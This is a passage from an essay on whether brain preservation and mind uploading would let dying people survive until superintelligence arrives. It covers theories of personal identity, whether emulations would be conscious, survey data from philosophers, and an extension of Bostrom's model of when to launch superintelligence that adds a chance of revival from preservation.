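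| Psychological view | Yes, if memories and character survive | Yes, if it is conscious and there is only one | Only if the records hold enough of the person's mind |
| Further-fact view | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |

A repaired brain is the easiest case. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) compares it to waking someone from a long coma. The organism view is the least reassuring, because it treats the brain as just one organ among others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that on this view, if surgeons put your brain into another person's head, you would stay behind with an empty skull and the other person would have a new brain. So if a patient stored only their head and doctors later gave it a new body, the person who woke might not be the patient. Some defenders of the organism view disagree, saying that removing a brain cuts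 the animal down to the size of a brain, and that the animal grows back when it gets a new body. Anyone who doubts their reply has a reason to pay for whole-body preservation.

The organism view and the brain view both rule out surviving as an emulation. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, argues that people are material things, and that a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once. Nobody can send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message. Whether or not scanning destroys the animal or brain, only information reaches the computer.

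Some enthusiasts for uploading reply that a person is a pattern rather than a material thing, and that a brain and a computer could both carry that pattern. Olson answers that people change, for example when they fall asleep, but patterns don't. Chairs arranged in a square can be moved into a circle, but the square itself never becomes circular. A person can therefore at most be a particular thing that has a pattern. Goldwater similarly argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, in which case there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book.

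### Two emulations of one person

The psychological view more readily allows that a person could survive as an emulation, but copying poses a serious problem for it. Suppose a company scans Nora's preserved brain and runs the emulation on two computers. Both emulations remember her childhood, and both got their memories from her brain in the same way, so if one of them is Nora, the other must be too. But they are two people, who will soon have different thoughts and friends, and one person can't be identical to two.

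The most common reply is that Nora survives only if exactly one later person continues her mental life. She would then wake up if a technician ran the file on one computer, but not if the technician ran it on two. Olson finds this arbitrary, since the second computer does nothing to the first. He adds that, on this view, if a scan left his brain unharmed and someone ran the copy, two people would continue his mental life, so he would cease to exist. For all he knows, Martians could be doing this now, and a new person with his memories would finish his sentence without anybody noticing.

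Other philosophers have tried to explain how Nora could survive as both emulations. David Lewis held that if someone is going to divide, there were two people all along, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. Michael Cerullo argued in "Uploading and Branching Identity" (2015) that a person's consciousness can continue in several later selves at once. Both views avoid the contradiction, but Lewis's implies that two people shared Nora's childhood, and Cerullo's gives up the ordinary idea that a person is only ever one individual.

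Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from an operation like the one on Thornley's Anna, which puts the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies. Most people would say that the person survives if only one hemisphere does, but on the usual psychological view, the person ceases to exist if both do. Yet nobody facing this operation would have a good reason to have the second hemisphere destroyed. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future will be mentally linked to you in the right way, rather than identity itself. Two people can provide that link as well as one can.

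If Parfit is right, the difference between forfeiting and postponing a benefit becomes less important after revival. Strictly speaking, Nora never receives the cure, because neither emulation is her, but she has everything that made surviving to receive it worth wanting. Parfit's argument is strong for the divided brain, where each half keeps working, but weaker for a single emulation of a destroyed brain, where many people feel that the patient would be dead. Parfit admitted that he had found it hard to persuade people otherwise.

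Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, defends a similar view by distinguishing a type from its tokens, as a novel is distinct from any printed copy. Uploading destroys the token but saves the type, and Walker thinks this may be worth the loss. Another copy can satisfy a reader who has lost the first, but it is less clear that an upload should satisfy the person whose token is destroyed. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who believe a person is only a pattern must explain why they want to survive in that sense, while people who keep the ordinary idea of survival must explain how uploading could achieve it.

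Olson uses another case to test whether copying leaves anything out. The British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Wittgenstein's brain and wants to question a replica, to spare the real man more suffering. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract tourists. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, so neither could apparently choose between the original and a copy. Olson takes this to suggest that neither would get the original. Someone who agrees with Parfit can answer that the two societies differ only in what they call the result, and that once we know how the new mind is linked to the old one, there is nothing left to find out.

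### How much of the benefit would arrive?

If mental links are what matters, revival might deliver only part of the benefit, because those links come in degrees. Suppose Nora's preserved brain is badly damaged, and a single emulation wakes with half the memories, intentions and traits she had before she died. The simplest rule is to count half the benefit, so if the emulation can expect to live 1,400 years, Nora gets the equivalent of 700. If the remaining links then weaken by 1% a year, as in the earlier illustration of McMahan's account, the 1,400 years count as 93 before halving and about 47 after. That is still more than the 29 years that an ordinary future of 40 expected years is worth with the same 1% weakening. A damaged revival could therefore be well worth having, because the life that follows is so long.

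But ordinary survival doesn't seem to work by proportion. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was six, yet nobody thinks that most of the child has died. Surgeons sometimes remove half of an epileptic patient's brain, and the family doesn't say that only half of the patient survived. These cases suggest a threshold rule, under which a patient with half of the links gets either the full 1,400 years or nothing, depending on which side of the threshold they fall. Nobody knows how to count the links, and there is no agreement on where to put the threshold.

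Partial survival is different from uncertain survival, even when the expected number of years is the same. A person who is sure that emulation preserves half of what matters can expect the equivalent of 700 years, and so can a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that it preserves everything and a 50% chance that it preserves nothing. Someone who is cautious about gambling with extra years should prefer partial survival, because uncertain survival could leave them with nothing.

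Two emulations of a patient shouldn't count as twice the benefit to that patient. If they did, a company could do more good for the dead by running one patient a million times than by reviving half a million different patients once each. Parfit's argument shows only that a second copy doesn't take away what the first provides. On the total view, the additional copies could still be valuable, but in the same way as any other new people.

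### Replacing a brain slowly or all at once

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive being uploaded and another that they would. In the first, a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him and runs the result, so there are now two conscious beings, the original (BioDave) and the upload (DigiDave). Most of us would naturally think that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain would turn him into Dave.

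For the second, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job, until all of it is silicon after 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him. If one could, losing a few brain cells on an ordinary day might be fatal too. So Dave seems to survive as a fully silicon mind. The surgeons could also do the work over hours, minutes, or even seconds. If he survives all of these, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

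The two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one must fail. Chalmers thinks an optimist should say that Dave survives the harmless scan as both BioDave and DigiDave, in the way Parfit's divided patient does. A pessimist should say that a person survives gradual replacement because of its intermediate stages, which instant replacement lacks. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to scan it. He is reasonably confident that gradual replacement is a form of survival.

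Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are more pessimistic. They wrote in 2012 that if scanning a brain moved a person into a computer, the person would have to jump from one place to the other without crossing the space between, which is not how people move. They think gradual replacement raises exactly the same problems.

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, agree that the two procedures stand or fall together, but they think people would survive both. Randal Koene founded Carboncopies, and Keith Wiley is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation. They imagine procedures that all end with exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and argue in two steps:

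1. Scanning a brain and building the copy across the room is equivalent to replacing every neuron at once inside the head. The copy is further away, but even a replacement inside the head sits 10 to 100 microns from the neuron whose job it takes over. Added up over a whole brain, those tiny jumps come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres.
2. Replacing every neuron at once is equivalent to replacing them slowly. Even a procedure that took 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and nobody can name a speed at which it would start to kill the patient.

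Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues against the second step because the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A tree survives the slow replacement of its cells, but if something instantly destroyed and replaced every cell, the result would be a new tree. Weber explains this by saying that an object lasts by causing its own later stages, and a new part helps with this only after it has spent some time working as part of the whole.

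He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 of the 100 parts are settled at any moment after the first few units. If ten change per unit, 70 are settled. If all 100 change at once, none are settled, and the object has had no part in causing what comes next. On Weber's account, gradual replacement turns the original brain into a silicon one, whereas instant replacement and scanning destroy it and supply another.

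Weber's reply shows that it is reasonable to trust gradual replacement without trusting scanning, which is all he sets out to show, but not that scanning fails to give people what they want from survival. Chalmers points out that whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship may depend only on how we use words, while survival seems to be more than that. If Parfit is right that mental links are what matter, a patient can accept everything Weber says about brains and still have little reason to mind a sudden replacement. Wiley and Koene's argument also has a weakness, because it gives no reason to prefer their optimism to the pessimism of Corabi and Schneider.

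This dispute matters for preserved patients because gradual replacement needs a working brain, in which each new part can take over from a neuron that is still firing. A chemically fixed brain has no firing neurons, so unless somebody first repairs it, the only procedure available is the one Weber thinks people would not survive. On his account, even repair might produce a replica if molecular machines replaced most of the brain's proteins while it was inactive, because the new parts would have no chance to become integrated before the old ones were gone.

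A patient who agrees with Weber therefore has a reason to choose vitrification without fixation and to leave instructions not to slice the brain. A patient who holds the broad psychological view should choose whichever method keeps the most information. Chalmers also considers patients whose custodians run a series of emulations from successively better scans and finally restart the original brain. An optimist could regard each emulation and the restarted brain as continuing the patient's life, while a pessimist would wait for the restarted brain.

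### Would an emulation be conscious?

An emulation could talk exactly like Nora and feel nothing. Then it wouldn't matter which theory of identity is right, because nobody would exist to benefit from the cure. The total view and person-affecting views both imply that the emulation would be no benefit, the total view because a machine that feels nothing adds no happiness to the sum.

*Functionalists* hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of, so a good enough emulation of a brain would be conscious. Others hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and that an emulated brain would not feel anything, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. Chalmers replies that some properties do survive simulation, since a simulated computer really computes. He adds that nobody understands how neurons produce experience either, so not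 understanding how silicon could do it is no special reason to doubt that it can.

Chalmers's main argument again uses gradual replacement. As silicon circuits replace Dave's neurons one at a time, his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. It would be very strange if replacing one neuron switched it off. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see the world in something like black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that consciousness would remain.

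The argument is persuasive, but it depends on circuits that copy each neuron's behaviour perfectly. Such circuits would make Dave say that nothing had changed whether or not it had, so his saying so is no evidence. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends with partly silicon brains, doubting that those friends are conscious will seem absurd. He is probably right about what people will believe, but they could all be mistaken, and a family that has a preserved brain sliced because of that belief can't undo it.

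The patient wakes up only if the emulation is both conscious and the same person, so the two probabilities multiply. Someone who thinks an emulation has a 60% chance of being conscious, and a 50% chance of being the patient if it is conscious, should give the patient a 30% chance of waking up.

### What philosophers think

Most philosophers who have answered the question accept or lean towards the view that uploading is death. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023).

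| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teleporter destroys the body and builds an exact copy from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Everyone who took the survey saw the teleporter question, and nearly 1,600 answered it. The uploading question went to a random sixth of participants and to others who chose to answer more questions, and about 1,000 people responded. The lower percentage for uploading may reflect doubts about whether a computer can be conscious, which don't arise for a copy made of flesh. In the same survey, 39.2% thought some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8% rejected this.

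The psychological view of identity was the most popular, at 43.7%, compared with 19.1% for the biological view and 14.9% for the further-fact view. Many philosophers who hold a psychological view must therefore doubt that uploading preserves the person. Some of them probably think the same brain has to continue, which Weber thinks is the closest thing to a standard view. Philosophers' answers still vary greatly with their theory of identity. Chalmers describes an earlier survey, from 2009, in which 67% of those with a psychological view thought the teleporter's passenger would survive, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

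The survey asked only whether an uploaded person survives, so these answers don't show how many philosophers think a patient would lose anything by being uploaded. Parfit could say that a replica would not be him and that being replaced by one is about as good as ordinary survival. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether uploading might serve people's interests just as well even if it can't move them into a computer. The survey also didn't cover repairing a preserved brain, which counts as survival under more theories of identity than uploading does.

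### Minds rebuilt from records

Most people who die leave no preserved brain, but many leave letters, photographs and recordings. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might combine these with medical scans, genetic material and friends' testimony to build something close to a working copy of the person's mind. He thinks someone who regards uploading as survival could regard such a reconstruction as survival too, only after a longer delay.

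In "Survival as a Digital Ghost" (2007), the philosopher Eric Steinhart describes a digital ghost, a program that stores a person's memories and imitates their beliefs and desires. He expects these ghosts to resemble people more closely as technology improves, and thinks people can survive in them. In "Digital Immortality" (2018), Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension, suggests that people record their daily lives and write detailed descriptions of themselves so that a future AI has more information for reconstructing them. He grants that this would be a kind of immortality only if a copy can be the same person.

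Even someone who thinks a perfect copy would be the same person should doubt that records can produce one. Many different minds could have left the same letters, just as many different brains could have left the same decayed tissue, and letters hold far less of a mind than a well-preserved brain does. For example, a man's papers may not show whether he regretted leaving the army. An AI could guess some of the missing facts from facts about people in general, but what people have in common wouldn't distinguish him from his neighbour.

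The AI could leave the unknown parts of the man's memory blank, and the result would be like a man with amnesia, or it could make them up. Psychological continuity requires the later person's memories to come from the earlier person's life. A memory reconstructed from a diary can meet this requirement, because the man wrote the entry from his own memory and the AI read it. An invented memory doesn't meet it, even if it happens to be true. The case that the man has come back therefore gets weaker as the AI invents more.

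The claim that a mind built to fit a person's records would be that person fails when the records are very thin. Two soldiers may have left only entries in an army register that list the same age, village and regiment. A mind built to fit one entry would fit the other equally well, but it can't be both men.

Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov have also discussed filling the gaps at random. They reason that if there are enough parallel worlds, each dead person will be recreated correctly in some of them. The existence of such worlds is speculative. If they do exist, nearly all of the minds created this way would be strangers who wrongly believed they had died and come back.

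A likeness can still help the people the dead man left behind. His widow may find comfort in a voice that jokes as he did and talks about the holidays in their photographs. To comfort her, the likeness needs to match only what she knew of him, and it needn't be conscious. But it doesn't give him any of the years he lost. If it is conscious and happy, a new person has gained a life. For someone who expects to die before AI's cures arrive, a large archive of recordings is therefore not a substitute for a well-preserved brain.

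## Would preservation make it reasonable to wait?

Brain preservation would make a longer wait reasonable if it gave most dying people a real chance of revival. Fewer than one in a million of them are preserved at present, so preservation has almost no effect on the best time to launch superintelligence. Universal access would have some effect, but probably not much with today's methods.

### The argument for preserving people instead of hurrying

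Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, the neuroscientist who co-wrote the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors, argued in 2026 that preservation weakens the case for rushing. People tolerate a large risk from AI because they are otherwise certain to die of something else. If they were sure they would still be around when superintelligence arrived, even if that took fifty years, they would have much less reason to take that risk. He therefore proposes preserving people who would die in the coming years and reviving them once the technology is safe.

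He doubts that the heads of AI companies hurry because they fear death. They are middle-aged, with decades of life ahead, and he thinks money and power are likelier motives. But "people are dying" is a more respectable reason for speed than wanting to control a powerful technology, so it can work as an argument even if it is nobody's real motive. Preservation would give those who favour slowing down an answer to that argument, but it would not remove the other motives.

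Bostrom had already considered the idea in the online discussion of his paper, where he agreed that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best timeline for people alive today. He thought progress in longevity medicine would be better still. He also thought current methods had a reasonable chance of preserving people successfully, and might have been good enough for decades. But hardly anyone uses them, and he saw formidable social obstacles. Suspension is also less attractive because it cuts people off from the life around them.

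So the two agree that preservation would justify a longer wait. How much longer depends on how many of the people who die could be revived.

### Adding preservation to the launch model

The extension below is an illustration and does not come from Bostrom or Zeleznikow-Johnston. Let q be the *recovery probability*, the chance that someone who dies before the launch is preserved and later revived, given that the launch goes well. In Bostrom's model, the share of today's people who can benefit from a launch after t years is e^(−m₀t), the share still alive. With preservation it becomes e^(−m₀t) + q(1 − e^(−m₀t)), and life expectancy is

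E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + [e^(−m₀t) + q(1 − e^(−m₀t))] × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀(1 − q) − m₁) / ((1 − q)(m₀ + r) + q × r × e^(m₀t))

When q is zero, this gives the same 32% threshold as before. A higher q favours waiting because less is lost when someone dies during the wait, since they may come back, and because each improvement in safety helps preserved people as well as the living.

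The table uses the earlier example, in which a launch today has a 50% risk and safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year. It leaves out discounting and assumes that q stays the same however long people spend in storage.

| Recovery probability (q) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 10% | 10.7 years | 29% | 795 years |
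| 25% | 14.4 years | 24% | 836 years |
| 50% | 25.3 years | 14% | 944 years |
| 75% | 52 years | 3% | 1,135 years |
| 100% | No limit | Approaches zero | Approaches 1,440 years |

In the last row, everyone who dies during the wait still gets the benefit later, so another year of safety work is always worthwhile. The limit on waiting already disappears once q passes about 97%, because the extra year of ordinary life people gain by waiting is then worth more than the small chance of dying and not coming back.

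The endless wait shouldn't be taken literally. Bostrom points out that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching without an extremely long delay could still be best, provided life afterwards would be much better, people discount the future somewhat, and safety keeps improving appreciably.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, roughly 14 years away. If a launch were possible today, that wait would be about right for living people at a q of 25%. Without preservation, it would give them a life expectancy of about 758 years, 16 fewer than the best wait would give but 58 more than an immediate launch would. Preservation would strengthen the case for such a delay, but in this example the case doesn't depend on it.

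When safety progress is slow, a small change in q can reverse the answer. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching now remains best until q reaches about 47%. Above that, the best plan is to wait indefinitely, because everyone now alive will eventually be either preserved or beyond help, and further delay harms neither group. At that rate, it would take almost 400 years to bring the risk down from 50% to 1%, and institutions would have to look after the preserved for longer than most countries have existed.

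### Five things that must go right

A person who dies before the launch can benefit from it only if five conditions hold. They must choose preservation and be able to get it. The procedure must keep the information behind their memories and character. The brain must survive in storage. Somebody must be able and willing to revive them. The person who wakes must be the one who died. If q is the product of the probabilities of these conditions, a low value for any one of them makes q low.

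The share of people who are preserved when they die can be estimated from records. Fortune (2024) reported that about 500 people worldwide were thought to have been frozen. McKenzie, in *How likely is brain preservation to work*, says the field has been growing by 8–9% a year. If that rate applies to the number of people preserved, about 40 to 45 more are preserved each year, out of 60 million who die.

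The other figures in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show how the factors combine. For universal access, the 20% for quality is based on assuming that teams reach half of all dying people in time and that a well-preserved brain has a 41% chance of keeping the information. The 41% was the neuroscientists' median estimate for long-term memories in animals.

| | Present uptake | Universal access |
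|---|---|---|
| Chooses preservation and gets it | 1 in a million | 80% |
| Procedure keeps the necessary information | 10% | 20% |
| Brain survives in storage | 90% | 90% |
| Somebody can and does revive the patient | 80% | 80% |
| The person who wakes is the patient | 60% | 60% |
| Recovery probability (q) | About 1 in 23 million | About 7% |
| Time added to the best wait | About 23 seconds | About 15 months |

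At present, q is limited by how few people sign up for preservation. Even if every other step were certain to succeed, q would be only one in a million, and the best wait would grow by about nine minutes. Better chemistry wouldn't change that unless it also led far more people to sign up.

If everyone had access to preservation, its quality would be the main limit on q. Persuading the last 20% of people to accept would raise q only from 7% to about 9%. If everyone who accepts were preserved well enough to keep the information, q would rise to 35% and the best wait to nearly 18 years. For q to reach 50%, the five factors would have to average about 87%.

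The factors are not independent, so multiplying them can understate the total. McKenzie argues that if today's best procedures keep the information, evidence for this will build up, and more customers, better teams, stronger organisations and more research into revival will follow. If the procedures lose it, neuroscientists will probably find out and the field will shrink.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the basic method works. If it does, good storage and eventual revival each have a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, storage and revival each have a 50% chance too, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But if the method works, storage and revival both succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the true chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 81% = 40.5%.

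The same dependence makes preservation a riskier basis for policy than a single value of q suggests. If the method loses something essential, it fails for nearly everyone at once. A government that extended a pause because it trusted preservation could find decades later that no one in storage could be revived.

### Sudden deaths and slow ones

The assumption that teams could reach half of all dying people is generous. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever say that preservation requires a quick, planned death, which excludes people who die unexpectedly and people who die slowly in hospice care.

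Song saw both problems when a former mentor died in 2016. The cryonics organisation Alcor had offered him free preservation, but nobody told Alcor he had died until Song heard two hours later and called. Recovering his body took several days. The delay hardly mattered for part of his brain, because he had already been in a coma for a week and one hemisphere had gone without blood.

McKenzie, who works for a preservation provider, considers practical failures the field's biggest problem. People die alone and lie undiscovered for days, medical examiners cut up brains to establish the cause of death, and relatives interfere. A large public service could prevent some of this with trained hospital teams and clear legal instructions, but it would arrive too late for a farmer who has a heart attack two hours from the nearest town.

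People who missed out on preservation would have a stronger complaint about delay than before. Bostrom notes that if a breakthrough will let most people live very long lives, those who die before it become much worse off than everyone else. A policymaker who gives priority to the worse off should then give their interests more weight, which favours an earlier launch. The same reasoning applies if preservation works for some people and not others. An average q of 50% could combine a high q for city hospital patients with a q close to zero for the rural poor.

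More people might want preservation if it were easy to get. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which about 70% of terminally ill patients had a strong will to live. But even enthusiasts put off signing up. The Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, describes a survey of cryonicists whose average age was 43. Nearly half either had not finished enrolling or planned to join "eventually". A service that preserved people unless they opted out would avoid this problem, though it would also preserve some who never wanted it.

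### Decades in storage

Song and Dever use the rule that each 10 °C of cooling halves the speed of chemical reactions. By that rule, liquid nitrogen slows reactions by a factor of about four million, and a century in storage does as much chemical damage as twelve or thirteen minutes at ordinary temperatures.

Cold storage has been more reliable than the organisations that provide it. The first cryonics groups depended on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration, and families usually stopped after a year or two. The Cryonics Society of California preserved its first patient, the psychologist James Bedford, in 1967. It later ran out of money, and all of its patients except Bedford thawed. Later organisations took the full payment in advance and planned to cover the running costs from the interest. This is much better, but war, fraud or a long financial crisis could still make the arrangement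 fail.

Storage losses shorten the best wait. If q is 50% for someone revived immediately, but each year in storage carries a 1% chance of permanent loss, the best wait falls from 25.3 years to about 20. Chemically fixed brains may be safer in storage, because they can tolerate an interruption in cooling that would ruin a brain preserved by cold alone.

Preservation would presumably not protect anyone from a superintelligence that killed everyone alive, so the formula applies the chance of a good launch to both the living and the preserved. Preserved people therefore have a strong interest in caution. Someone already in storage who faced only that 1% yearly loss would want to wait about 22 years, until the launch risk had fallen to 16%.

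Other disasters could also destroy preserved people during the wait. Bostrom worries about a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order, even one from which humanity later recovered. Survivors might rebuild within a century, but they would be unlikely to maintain the supply of liquid nitrogen in the meantime. Preservation contributes to people's individual safety but not their collective safety, and Bostrom thinks their own interests would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if they could have both.

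### Waking up in another time

A revived patient might have lost a home, a profession and everyone they knew. If this made each year after revival worth 80% as much as a year for someone who had never been preserved, a q of 50% would enter the model as 40%, and the best wait would be about 20 years instead of 25.

How much a patient loses depends on the length of the wait and on who else chose preservation. A woman who died ten years before the launch might wake to find her children alive and her husband revived too. After two centuries she would know nobody, unless her family had also been preserved. Universal access to preservation would therefore make revival more attractive to each patient. A wait of two or three decades would also separate people far less than the centuries usual in cryonics stories.

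Even when revival is possible, someone has to choose to do it. Reviving the few hundred people now in storage could be a project for enthusiasts. But if 80% of the people who die each year chose preservation, more than a billion would be waiting after 25 years. They couldn't vote, protest or sue, and the living might prefer to spend the money on themselves.

On the total view, creating equally happy new people would be just as good as reviving preserved patients, while person-affecting views favour reviving the patients. A government that had asked people to accept preservation in place of an earlier cure would also have made a promise to revive them. Later governments might break that promise, but with so many people in storage, most voters would have a parent or grandparent among them. Those voters would probably protect the patients better than a contract with a company that may not exist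 by the time revival is possible.

### Slowing ageing instead

Longevity medicine could also make waiting less harmful. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) argues that despair about ageing makes people more willing to take risks with AI, and that visible progress against ageing would make them more patient.

Wood directs the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which is raising money to test combinations of treatments in middle-aged mice. The mice are 18 months old and would normally live to about 30 months. The goal is to at least double their remaining time, which would be like 50-year-olds living to 110 on average instead of 80. The foundation's first project combined four treatments. Their effects added up, but not enough to reach the goal. The next project will use eight.

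Longevity medicine has large advantages over preservation. Far more people would accept it, because they already take pills to live longer. Doctors could see within years whether it worked. Patients would stay with their families and have no reason to wonder whether they were still the same person. In the launch model, halving the yearly death rate changes the best wait about as much as a nearly 40% chance of recovery from preservation.

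But the treatments would have to arrive soon. In the running example, if people know that the death rate will halve within about 13 years, the best plan is to launch after 19.4 years. If the halving will take longer, too many people die in the meantime, and launching after 8.8 years is still best.

Wood, who is raising money for the research, offers an illustrative timetable in which affordable treatments make older people biologically at least ten years younger by 2040. An adult's chance of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so the treatments would cut that chance by somewhat more than half. But 2040 is about 14 years away, so even on this timetable the benefit would come slightly too late to change the best launch date in this example. It would matter more if the launch were further off anyway or if safety work took longer to reduce the risk.

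Preservation and drugs that slow ageing mostly help different people. Such a drug does little for someone with weeks to live, who might still choose preservation, while a healthy 40-year-old has much more to gain from the drug. Neither requires anyone to launch superintelligence first, and a government that wanted to slow AI could pay for both.

### What to tell a dying patient

Suppose a government delays superintelligence by 20 years, and a woman with a year to live says she might have been cured if it had launched earlier. Offering her preservation would give her some chance of a future, but it might be a poor substitute for the cure she could have had.

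If she can plan her death so that a team preserves her well, the other figures from the table make her q 41% × 90% × 80% × 60%, or about 18%. An immediate launch with a 50% risk would give her an expected 700 years. If the launch comes after 20 years, when the risk is 18%, preservation gives her about 207 expected years. She would need a q above 61% to prefer the delay for her own sake. If an immediate launch had only a 20% chance of success, a q of 28% would be enough.

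The delay may be justified because it protects billions of other people. That would justify asking her to bear a loss, but it wouldn't make preservation an equal exchange, and a government shouldn't present it as one. The offer is also worth nothing to her if she believes that whoever woke up would be a copy of her.

Doctors seem fairly open to offering preservation. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 76% considered requests for preservation no more ethically problematic than requests for other experimental treatments. But about half of those doctors chose the answer "similarly ethically problematic", so the figure is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. Of the 221 doctors who added comments, 22 both defended the patient's right to choose and worried that only the rich could afford preservation.

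Public funding would address that worry, but preserving everyone who dies would cost about $2.7 trillion a year at the $45,000 that one American provider charges to preserve a brain. A large service might be much cheaper per person, but it would need surgical teams close to almost every deathbed.

Money wouldn't remove the hardest part of the offer, which is that the woman's best chance of being well preserved is an assisted death, perhaps months before her illness would have killed her. She would be giving up time with her family for a benefit that nobody has received. If she refuses, she loses as much from the delay as she would have without the offer.
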